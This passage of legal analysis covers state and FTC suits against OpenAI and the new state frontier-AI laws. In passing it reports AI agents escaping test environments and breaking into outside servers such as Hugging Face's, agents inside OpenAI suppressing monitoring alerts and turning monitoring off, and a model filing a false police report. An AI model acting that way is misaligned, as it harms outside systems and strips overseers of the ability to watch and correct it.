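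The public nuisance claim is about danger to everyone who relies on a computer network. Under the Civil Code, a nuisance can be anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California's Supreme Court added in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a street gang case, that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing meets this standard because whatever society gains from unsafe tests is worth less than the damage they could do to companies, public bodies and people who go online.

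He also says that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the company's experiments. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, the state does not need this argument for standing and can use it to show how much harm the danger already causes.

### What the figure of 80 incidents means

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta's statement to the press called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That wording makes the other incidents sound more like the attack than the complaint does. OpenAI can hardly dispute the figure, since it comes from the company, but it can dispute what the figure means. A broad definition of losing control would include not only an agent that spends two days inside another company's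 servers but also one that sends a single request to a website outside its test.

The count also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched for incidents and which ones it chose to report. On 16 September it published a framework under which it would disclose incidents even when it was unsure they mattered. A company that searches its records thoroughly and reports doubtful cases will have a higher count than one that does neither. The count could also be too low, since OpenAI learned of its most serious incident from the victim. Bonta says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

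Nobody can calculate a rate from the 80 incidents without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. If it ran a million, it lost control in one run out of 12,500. A rate that low might reassure an engineer, but a judge in a nuisance case would care more about how often and how badly outsiders are affected. The dozens of organizations that OpenAI has warned about entry by its agents are better evidence of this than the 80 incidents.

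### Penalties, profits and orders

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That sum is the legal maximum, and the judge sets the actual amount after considering such things as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. The statute does not define a single violation, so the total depends mostly on how the judge counts. Some rough arithmetic for two defendants at the maximum shows the range:

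- One violation for each of 80 incidents gives 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.
- One violation for each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face gives 17,600 × 2 × $2,500 = $88 million.
- One violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading safety claim, an invented number, gives 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

California judges have accepted large violation counts where a company misled many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI therefore risks larger penalties from the claim about its statements than from the claim about break-ins, although the break-ins are the more alarming allegation.

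California also wants OpenAI to give up profits it made through unfair competition and to restore money or property to people who lost it. Private plaintiffs can't obtain those profits under the Unfair Competition Law, but a 2023 statute lets the attorney general seek them. The state would have to identify profits that came from the misconduct, which is hard because the model that attacked Hugging Face was experimental and not yet earning anything. Restoration covers only what the defendant acquired from the victim, such as a subscription fee, so it would probably not repay Hugging Face for the cost of its investigation.

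The state mainly wants to change how OpenAI works. Bonta is seeking an injunction against further violations and an order to abate, or remove, the nuisance. An abatement order can require a defendant to do more than stop the harmful conduct. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a state appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove old lead paint from houses, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing of the danger.

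For OpenAI, abatement could mean better isolation of its test environments, live monitoring that staff must respond to, or prompt reports to the state of any escapes. A judge could check whether the company had taken steps like these, while an order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce. These remedies are also much more modest than the halt to new models that the four nonprofits requested in the same court four days earlier.

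### Why the attorney general needs no injury

The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to have lost money or property. In *People v. Pacific Land Research Co.* (1977), California's Supreme Court described a suit by the state for an injunction and penalties as "fundamentally a law enforcement action". The attorney general can also sue to end a public nuisance without meeting the special-injury rule that stops most private plaintiffs.

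The nonprofits' suit shows the value of this exemption. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes incidents that Bonta's suit omits because another developer was responsible, such as an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. But the nonprofits must first show a loss, and they rely on the resources they diverted from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The companies can spend months contesting that claim before the case turns to safety, a delay that Bonta should largely avoid.

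OpenAI can't easily move the state's suit to federal court, because a state does not count as a citizen under the rule on disputes between citizens of different states. OpenAI could still argue that the claims depend on federal law, for instance if Bonta relies on the federal hacking statute.

### Acting before the next attack

The Unfair Competition Law allows a court to issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage in unfair competition". An attorney general can therefore sue before a model is released if the company announces a plan that would break the law. The attorney general must still prove what the company proposes to do and why it would be unlawful. A general expectation that a new model will be dangerous would not be enough.

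Public nuisance law can also cover harm that has not yet happened. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes nonbinding summaries of American law, called Restatements, that courts often follow. Under its Restatement (Second) of Torts, damages require significant harm, but for an injunction "harm need only be threatened". State judges have long applied this reasoning to fire hazards. In *County of San Diego v. Carlstrom* (1961), for example, an appeals court treated dilapidated buildings as a public nuisance because of the danger of fire, so the county could act before they burned.

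A building likely to catch fire is already a dangerous condition, which an inspector can examine. Bonta would make the same argument about a test environment from which agents keep escaping. That puts him in a better position than Hunt, but he still has to prove that the danger exists now.

A trial could be years away, so the rule on preliminary injunctions could matter as much as the claims themselves. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over what a company could put in a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court gave governments a considerably easier test than the federal one in *Winter*. The county said that the company was taking waste its permit did not cover. The court set out the following steps, which apply when a government sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions:

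1. The government must show that it is reasonably probable that it will win in the end.
2. If it does, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. The judge then compares the actual harm to each side, along with how certain the outcome of the case is, and decides whether an injunction is proper.

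The government therefore does not initially have to prove irreparable harm, because the legislature has decided that violating the law is harmful enough to stop. In *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020), a state appeals court applied this test when it upheld a preliminary injunction under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's labor law. The injunction barred Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as independent contractors, which would have forced both companies to reorganize their businesses.

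If Bonta asked for an order to suspend some of OpenAI's testing, the company would have a strong argument at the third step, because it could lose a lead over competitors that it might never regain. It could add that the state benefits from its success. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI would find it much harder to oppose an order to isolate and monitor tests properly. It says it is already strengthening its isolation and monitoring, so it would have to explain why a legal duty to do so would cause it grave harm.

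### Is testing a business practice?

OpenAI could argue that the Unfair Competition Law protects customers and competitors, and that an internal experiment involves neither. Nobody bought the experimental models, and ChatGPT subscribers got the same service whether or not agents had escaped from a laboratory.

California courts read the law broadly, which weakens the argument, though it has some intuitive force. In *Hewlett v. Squaw Valley Ski Corp.* (1997), a state appeals court applied the law to a ski resort that had unlawfully felled trees in the course of its business, even though it had not cheated its skiers. Testing is likewise part of making the product that OpenAI sells. OpenAI might do better to argue that an accidental escape isn't a "practice", since the company neither chose nor wanted it. Bonta would answer that the practice was the decision to keep testing dangerous models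 in a flawed environment.

The claim about misleading statements connects the testing to customers more directly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a campaigner accused Nike of lying about working conditions in the foreign factories that made its shoes. California's Supreme Court held 4–3 that the state could regulate these statements as commercial speech, because Nike had made them about its own operations to maintain its sales. Few shoppers could have detected any effect of those conditions on the shoes. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be liable for false claims about how it tests models even if ChatGPT worked as advertised.

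The exact wording of OpenAI's statements will therefore matter. A promise to take safety seriously is probably too vague to deceive anyone, unlike a promise that staff watch every test in real time, which is either true or false. The Preparedness Framework may fall between the two. OpenAI could describe it as a set of goals for its own staff, though that would be awkward because the company publishes it to reassure the public.

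### Do past escapes prove a continuing danger?

An injunction governs future conduct, so a court will not normally grant one over conduct that has ended. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a state appeals court rejected a request for an injunction over alleged manipulation of California's electricity market, because nothing showed that the conduct would recur. OpenAI says it has since published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

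OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out over a problem common to all the major labs would not be much of a defense, since an official may sue one offender before the others. It could even help Bonta, because it suggests that nobody yet knows how to prevent escapes reliably. Two of OpenAI's own disclosures also suggest this, and Bonta cites both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures are more useful to Bonta than the July attack, because they suggest that the safeguards OpenAI adopted after the attack might not work.

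It is harder to say whether the danger is a *public* nuisance. Each server the agents entered has an owner who can sue over the intrusion, and OpenAI can argue that adding up private injuries does not make a public one. The state's best answer is that any computer connected to the internet could be next, because no owner can predict where an escaped agent will go. That answer is persuasive if escapes are frequent and serious, so the details of the 80 incidents matter here too.

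OpenAI may also object that the suit stretches public nuisance to cover a new technology. Courts have often been wary of applying it to makers of lawful products, partly because a seller can't control what a buyer does. That concern hardly applies here, since OpenAI ran the tests on its own systems and could have stopped them at any time. In this respect the case is more like a traditional suit over a dangerous factory than the recent suits over opioids or lead paint.

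### The state's power over OpenAI as a charity

Bonta also has authority over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, though he did not need that authority for the November suit. OpenAI (2025) told him in a letter that its founders had thought a public charity "the most effective vehicle" for ensuring that very capable AI benefits humanity. A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose. The public benefits from them but usually can't sue to protect them, so the law makes the attorney general responsible for doing so. Delaware's attorney general shares that responsibility because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

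In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business so that it could raise money more easily. A coalition of nonprofits asked Bonta to intervene in a *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, arguing that billions of dollars in charitable assets should go to independent nonprofits. He did not go that far. On 28 October 2025 he announced a memorandum of understanding under which he would not oppose the reorganization, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, accepted similar commitments. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The main safety commitments were:

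- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee that belongs to the Foundation oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
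- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms give the attorneys general something Hunt wanted from the court in Hawaii, a way to hold OpenAI to promises about safety and governance. But the promises are mostly about who decides, and they leave the safety committee to judge how much risk is acceptable. An attorney general could object if OpenAI's directors had put investors first in a safety decision, but would have more difficulty if the committee had considered a risk honestly and misjudged it. An outsider would also find it hard to tell which had happened.

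Only a few people could enforce the terms. Bonta can act on his agreement with OpenAI, and both attorneys general can sue over a misuse of charitable assets. The Foundation's directors could also go to court to protect its mission. ChatGPT users and state residents are not parties to the agreement, so they would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI and the state meant to let the public enforce it. California also lets a private person sue over a charity if the attorney general gives permission.

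### Musk's suit as a donor

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose without the state. He had helped found OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, and he sued it in federal court in California in August 2024. He alleged that its leaders had broken the promise on which he gave the money by turning the charity into a profitable business. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) also alleges racketeering, false advertising and antitrust violations. Bonta's office declined to join the case.

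Traditionally, someone who gives money to a charity has no right to sue over how the charity uses it. Musk argued that his donations were more than gifts because they had created a charitable trust, which is property that its holder must use for a particular charitable purpose. On a more modern view, a person who sets up such a trust may enforce it, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. Musk therefore had a personal stake that Hunt lacked, but it was in how his money was used, not in the safety of OpenAI's models.

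In March 2025 the judge denied Elon Musk a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's reorganization and offered him an early trial instead. She considered it a toss-up whether his donations had created a trust, since he relied largely on emails instead of a formal agreement, and a toss-up does not meet the *Winter* test. An attorney general with the same evidence might also have failed to show that victory was "reasonably probable" under *IT Corp.*, but would have faced no argument over standing and could have used a subpoena to look for better documents first.

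OpenAI completed the reorganization that October, before the trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. Such suits are difficult to time. Hunt sued too early to show a harm, while Musk lost because the jury thought he should have acted sooner on a change that had taken place over several years.

A California statute gives the attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, compared with only a few years for a private plaintiff like Musk. If a claim arose in 2019, when OpenAI set up its first for-profit company, he could bring it until 2029. Attorney General Bonta accepted the 2025 reorganization, so it would be awkward for him to challenge it now, but he can still sue over later breaches of the commitments he obtained in return.

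## Florida, eight other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, five months before California. It filed weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and its complaint concerns ChatGPT, which millions of Floridians already use, rather than laboratory experiments. Eight more states sued in October, and Oregon followed in November. By then, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation of the industry.

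### Florida's ten counts

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the suit in the state circuit court for Highlands County and asked for a jury. In the *Complaint* (2026), he accuses five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, of selling ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers while knowing it could encourage self-harm, help people plan violence and foster dependence. He brings ten claims, known as counts, under different sources of legal authority.

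| Counts | Claims | What entitles the state to sue |
|---|---|---|
| I–IV | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, including the collection of children's data | Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| V–IX | Negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation | The attorney general's common-law powers |
| X | Public nuisance | Florida's nuisance statutes and common law |

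The trade practices act expressly allows the attorney general's office to sue after it has investigated and decided that a case serves the public interest. The office can ask for an injunction, compensation for consumers, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida need not prove that the company did know. The state says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a judge counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

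Florida relies on two definitions of an unfair practice. The older one covers conduct that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The newer one, which Florida courts took from federal law, covers a practice that causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. OpenAI will prefer the newer definition because it allows the company to weigh ChatGPT's usefulness to millions of people against the injury.

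Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. Under the trade practices act, Florida courts can hold an executive liable for a deception that he took part in or knowingly allowed, but running the company is not enough by itself. Florida alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features to release and pushed out GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without enough safety review. Altman has reserved the objection that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. He lives in California, so the state's lawyers will have to connect his own decisions to Florida, not just show that the company has customers there.

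### Whose injury is it?

The five common-law counts are harder to justify. Negligence and product liability law compensate people the defendant has hurt, such as a user whom ChatGPT misled or a parent who lost a child, and the state of Florida is neither. Uthmeier argues that the attorney general may bring common-law claims whenever the public interest requires it, and he has good authority for that. In *State of Florida ex rel. Shevin v. Exxon Corp.* (1976), a federal appeals court held that Florida's attorney general keeps the broad traditional powers of the office unless the legislature takes them away. But the power to sue on the state's behalf doesn't prove that the state has a valid claim.

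A Florida appeals court rejected a comparable suit in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001). Miami-Dade County had sued gun makers to recover the cost of police and emergency services after shootings, and to make them design safer guns. The court ruled that the county could not charge the companies for its ordinary public services, and said the county was trying to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary". A state has wider powers than a county, but OpenAI can make the same argument about chatbots. Florida took a safer approach against tobacco companies in 1994, when its legislature passed a statute that let the state sue them for the cost of treating smokers.

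The doctrine of *parens patriae* partly fills the gap, because it lets a state sue over harm to its residents' general wellbeing. The leading case is *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Puerto Rico said that apple growers in Virginia had turned away Puerto Rican workers in favor of Jamaicans, although federal rules gave priority to workers from the United States. Fewer than 800 temporary jobs were at stake, but the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Justice Byron White explained that a state must have an interest of its own, apart from those of particular residents, and he described two that qualify:

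- the health and wellbeing, both physical and economic, of its residents in general;
- its residents' fair share of the benefits of belonging to the United States.

The harm must affect a substantial part of the population, but White set no minimum number and counted indirect effects, such as the stigma that discrimination imposes on people who never applied for the jobs. He suggested asking whether the state would probably try to address the injury through legislation if it could. Florida should easily pass this test, since states already legislate on children's use of online services. It would fail if it sued only to collect money for particular families, who can sue for themselves.

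*Parens patriae* can give a state standing to sue, but the state still needs a valid legal claim and must prove the harm it predicts. In 1900 Chicago opened a canal that sent its sewage toward the Mississippi River instead of Lake Michigan. Missouri sued at once, fearing that typhoid would reach St. Louis. The Supreme Court held in 1901 that a state could sue to protect its residents' health from such a danger. Five years later, after hearing the evidence, it ruled against Missouri. One experiment had traced a harmless microbe from the canal to the St. Louis water intake, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes was not satisfied that typhoid germs survived the same journey.

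The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack called the risk to their states "imminent". Federal courts use the same word in their test for a future injury, so it could help a state that sued there on behalf of its residents. Judges in such cases commonly expect a state to meet the requirements of both *Lujan* and *Snapp*. A judge would still want to know which systems the agents were likely to enter next. The attorneys general could avoid that question by suing in state court under state consumer laws, which most of the states that have sued OpenAI have mainly relied on.

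### The fight over the courtroom

OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court on 2 July, relying on Count IV. That count alleges that ChatGPT collects data from children under 13 in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires notice to parents and their consent. OpenAI argued that a federal judge should hear a claim based on a federal statute, especially when it raises a new question about how the statute applies to AI.

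Uthmeier expressly disclaimed any federal claim because COPPA lets a state attorney general sue on behalf of residents only in federal court. He cites the breach of COPPA only as evidence that the company's conduct was unfair under Florida law. The state also pointed out that it had made many other allegations of deception that had nothing to do with children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Judge Cannon sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (14 September 2026).

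Florida lost more than two months to the dispute, but it had good reason to fight. New Mexico kept a similar suit against Meta in its own courts. Tom's Hardware reports that a jury there imposed a $375 million penalty and that in August the state won a further $567 million to abate a public nuisance.

Companies used to have another way to move such cases to federal court, under a federal statute covering "mass actions", in which 100 or more people claim money together. When Mississippi sued makers of liquid crystal displays for overcharging its residents, the companies argued that those residents were the real plaintiffs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014) because the state was the only plaintiff.

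### Florida asks for an order before trial

Two weeks after the case returned to Highlands County, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes a 39-page motion with six requests. Most concern the product Floridians use. OpenAI would have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, stop collecting young children's data without proper notice and consent, and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. It would also have to warn users of the risks at each login, and ChatGPT could no longer refer to itself in the first person, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

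Florida's remaining request is much broader and would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. In support, Uthmeier cites the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents and Altman's calls for AI companies to slow down. He describes the motion as an answer to the company's "cry for help".

Altman's public statements are useful evidence that the danger is real, but agreeing that governments should set rules does not mean consenting to rules written by one state's attorney general. OpenAI replied that it would end its September pause in training only when it had additional safeguards. According to California, the pause ended three days after Florida filed its motion, which might trouble a judge inclined to rely on voluntary restraint.

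Uthmeier argues that he need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, because Florida law does not also require a state to prove irreparable harm when it enforces a statute that provides for injunctions. This resembles the rule that California's courts apply to their own government, and it would help him most with the requests about children and advertising. He would have more trouble using it to control model development. The act regulates trade and commerce, and OpenAI can argue that a model still in training has not been offered to anyone in Florida. An order on development would also govern work that the company does in California and sells worldwide. No report of a ruling on the motion has surfaced.

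### Nine more states in their own courts

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They accuse the company of breaking state consumer protection laws by misleading users about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which carries a Reuters account, calls the suits the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

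The complaints differ in their details. West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities in Mason County, and Nebraska added a claim under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which regulates online services that children use. Arizona focuses on ChatGPT's design, alleging that the chatbot flatters users and imitates emotional understanding to keep them talking. Journal du Net's *Aux Etats-Unis, des procès en cascade contre OpenAI* reported that several states also cite the escaped agents and that Montana can draw on an unusually protective privacy law.

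The maximum penalty per violation also varies. It is $50,000 under Nebraska's design code and $40,000 under Iowa's consumer fraud law, compared with $10,000 in Florida and $2,500 in California. A suit by a small state with high penalties could therefore cost a defendant as much as one by a large state, depending on how the judge counts violations.

The eight states are also asking for an order that would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so a judge could not easily tell whether OpenAI had complied. Iowa wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until independent parties have verified the safeguards, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, otto stati USA fanno causa*. This request is more practical because outside verification would at least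 give the court something to check.

OpenAI says that no system is perfect and that it has introduced protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) also reports that the company offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry.

A defendant ordinarily has 30 days after receiving a complaint to move the case to federal court. No reports have emerged of OpenAI trying to move these eight cases, and Cannon's decision in Florida would not encourage it to. On 4 December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the suits as cases that each state had brought in its own court.

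If the cases stay in state court, no single judge can take charge of them all, as one could in federal court. OpenAI would have to defend itself separately in each state, and a win in Idaho would not bind Iowa, which was not a party to that case. A loss in one state could count against OpenAI in another, because some state courts let a new plaintiff rely on facts that the defendant has already contested and lost. This favors the states, but their judges could also issue conflicting orders about the same chatbot, which would strengthen OpenAI's argument for a national law.

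Oregon filed its own suit on 17 November in Multnomah County. It brings two claims under its trade practices law, plus negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance, and seeks at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state reportedly based the figure on the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or have access to it. Many children with access will not have been harmed, so the calculation may not survive a trial. Oregon does, however, address the difficulty with Florida's common-law counts by putting a sum on what it says the state itself has lost.

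### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can act against a business anywhere in the country. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Under Congress's definition, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC therefore does not need to show that anyone has already been injured if it can show that injury is likely.

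The FTC's case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, raised the question of how likely an injury must be for a practice to be unfair. A file with personal details of about 9,300 patients had been exposed on a file-sharing network, but the FTC had no proof that anyone had misused it. In 2016 the commission decided that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if its probability was low. This is close to Andrew Sand's proposal to measure fear of future harm by its expected value. A federal appeals court suspended the FTC's order that year, saying it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) the court threw out the order for a different reason. The order required a reasonable security program without saying what that meant, so it was too vague for a judge to enforce. An order to make AI models reasonably safe would have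 the same defect.

The FTC has also become warier of cases based on how people might misuse an AI tool. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled, but in December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled the settlement order because it concluded that the original complaint did not meet the law's requirements. The new leadership objected to condemning a product merely because someone could misuse it.

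Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission ask a federal court for an injunction if it believes that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. This power seems well suited to stopping a release. The FTC would also face an easier test than a private plaintiff, because the court weighs the commission's chance of success and the interests on each side without requiring separate proof of irreparable harm.

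In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), however, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia took the words "about to violate" literally. The FTC alleged that ViroPharma, a drug company, had made many meritless filings with regulators to delay cheaper versions of its antibiotic. The FTC sued in 2017, five years after the filings ended. The court dismissed the case because the commission had not described a violation that was happening or about to happen. A past violation and a general likelihood that it would recur were not enough. Federal courts in California, where OpenAI is based, have been more willing to act on a real danger of repetition.

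Under the *Shire* rule, the FTC would struggle to get an injunction over the Hugging Face attack alone, particularly if OpenAI had since fixed its test environment. It would have a better chance if it sued while unsafe tests were continuing, or after a company had set a date for a release that would break the law. Without an injunction, the FTC can still use its own slower procedure to order a company to stop a practice after a hearing before an administrative judge.

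The commission lost much of its power to recover money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's businesses had misled borrowers about the cost of short-term loans, and a judge had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not repayment. The FTC can still recover money for consumers in other ways, such as by suing over a breach of one of its rules. But it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, whereas Florida can seek penalties for a first willful violation. One exception is children's privacy, where the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of its COPPA rule.

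An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and testimony in such an inquiry and ask a court to enforce the demand, but it does not have to sue at the end. No complaint from the investigation has been reported. After *AMG* and *Shire*, the records the inquiry produces, and any promises the companies make to end it, may matter more than the prospect of a large judgment.

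### When the federal government had no standing

A government that is not enforcing a law of its own has to meet the ordinary federal test for standing, and it can fail.

On 28 April 2025 Hawaii announced that it would sue fossil fuel companies. Two days later the US government sued Hawaii in federal court to prevent it, and Hawaii filed its own suit the next day. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), Judge Helen Gillmor, who had dismissed the collider case in 2008, ruled that the United States lacked standing. She counted four predictions on which its claim depended:

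1. what Hawaii would allege, and against which companies;
2. that Hawaii would win;
3. that the companies would then change their behavior in a particular way;
4. that the change would harm federal interests such as commerce and energy policy.

Gillmor called this conjecture. The government had also failed to show that Hawaii would cause the harm, because the last steps depended on how companies chose to respond. She could not easily provide a remedy either, because federal judges generally do not stop cases in state courts.

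The United States' first prediction, that Hawaii would try to regulate greenhouse gas emissions, was wrong. Hawaii instead accused the companies of deceptive marketing. Gillmor held that standing depends on the facts on the day a suit begins, so Hawaii's later complaint could not help the United States. She considered that complaint anyway and reached the same result. The United States had declined a chance to amend its own complaint, and she dismissed the case for good on 15 April 2026. A federal court in Michigan had rejected a similar suit in January.

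By this reasoning, the federal government could not easily stop a state from suing an AI company by predicting that a large judgment would slow the American AI industry. Gillmor noted that the United States was not challenging a Hawaii law. If a state's statute conflicted with a federal one, the government would have a stronger claim that it had itself been injured.

A regulator can enforce a law without predicting harm, because the legislature already made that prediction when it banned the conduct. A speeding driver owes the fine even on an empty road. Florida can likewise win its deception count by proving that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead consumers, without predicting what ChatGPT will do.

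Florida's request to control new models relies much more on a forecast. The trade practices act does not require a developer to get anyone's approval, so Florida would have to persuade the judge that models nobody has built yet will probably harm Floridians. The eight states that want to restrict self-improving models have the same problem, even though they are suing under statutes that don't require them to show an injury. A legislature could solve it by requiring developers to get outside approval. An attorney general would then only have to prove that a developer had gone ahead without it.

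## Laws written for frontier AI: who may enforce them

California, New York and Illinois, the first three American states to pass laws for frontier AI, require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about the risks. The laws do not require developers to get outside approval before a release. Only officials can collect the penalties.

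### The three laws compared

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) reached its final form in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 became law that July. The Illinois act follows the other two closely, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

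The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

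The comparison below uses the enacted texts: AGORA's unofficial copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
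| Breaches | Missing or inadequate documents; false statements; unreported incidents; failure to follow the developer's own plan | As in California, plus operating without a filed disclosure statement | As in New York, plus failure to have an independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | As in New York |
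| Can a court stop a release? | The act gives no such power | The act gives no such power | The act gives no such power |
| Private suits | No express bar, but only the attorney general can recover the penalty; whistleblowers can sue | The act creates no private right of action | The act creates no private right of action; whistleblowers can sue under another statute |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
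| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the safety plan and audit |

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on each release and report serious incidents, but the acts set no penalty if it doesn't. A heavily funded startup with little revenue could be in this position.

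New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, so a developer can file a complete and accurate one for a dangerous model. The penalty for a year without a statement would be $365,000, and officials can impose it after a hearing without going to court.

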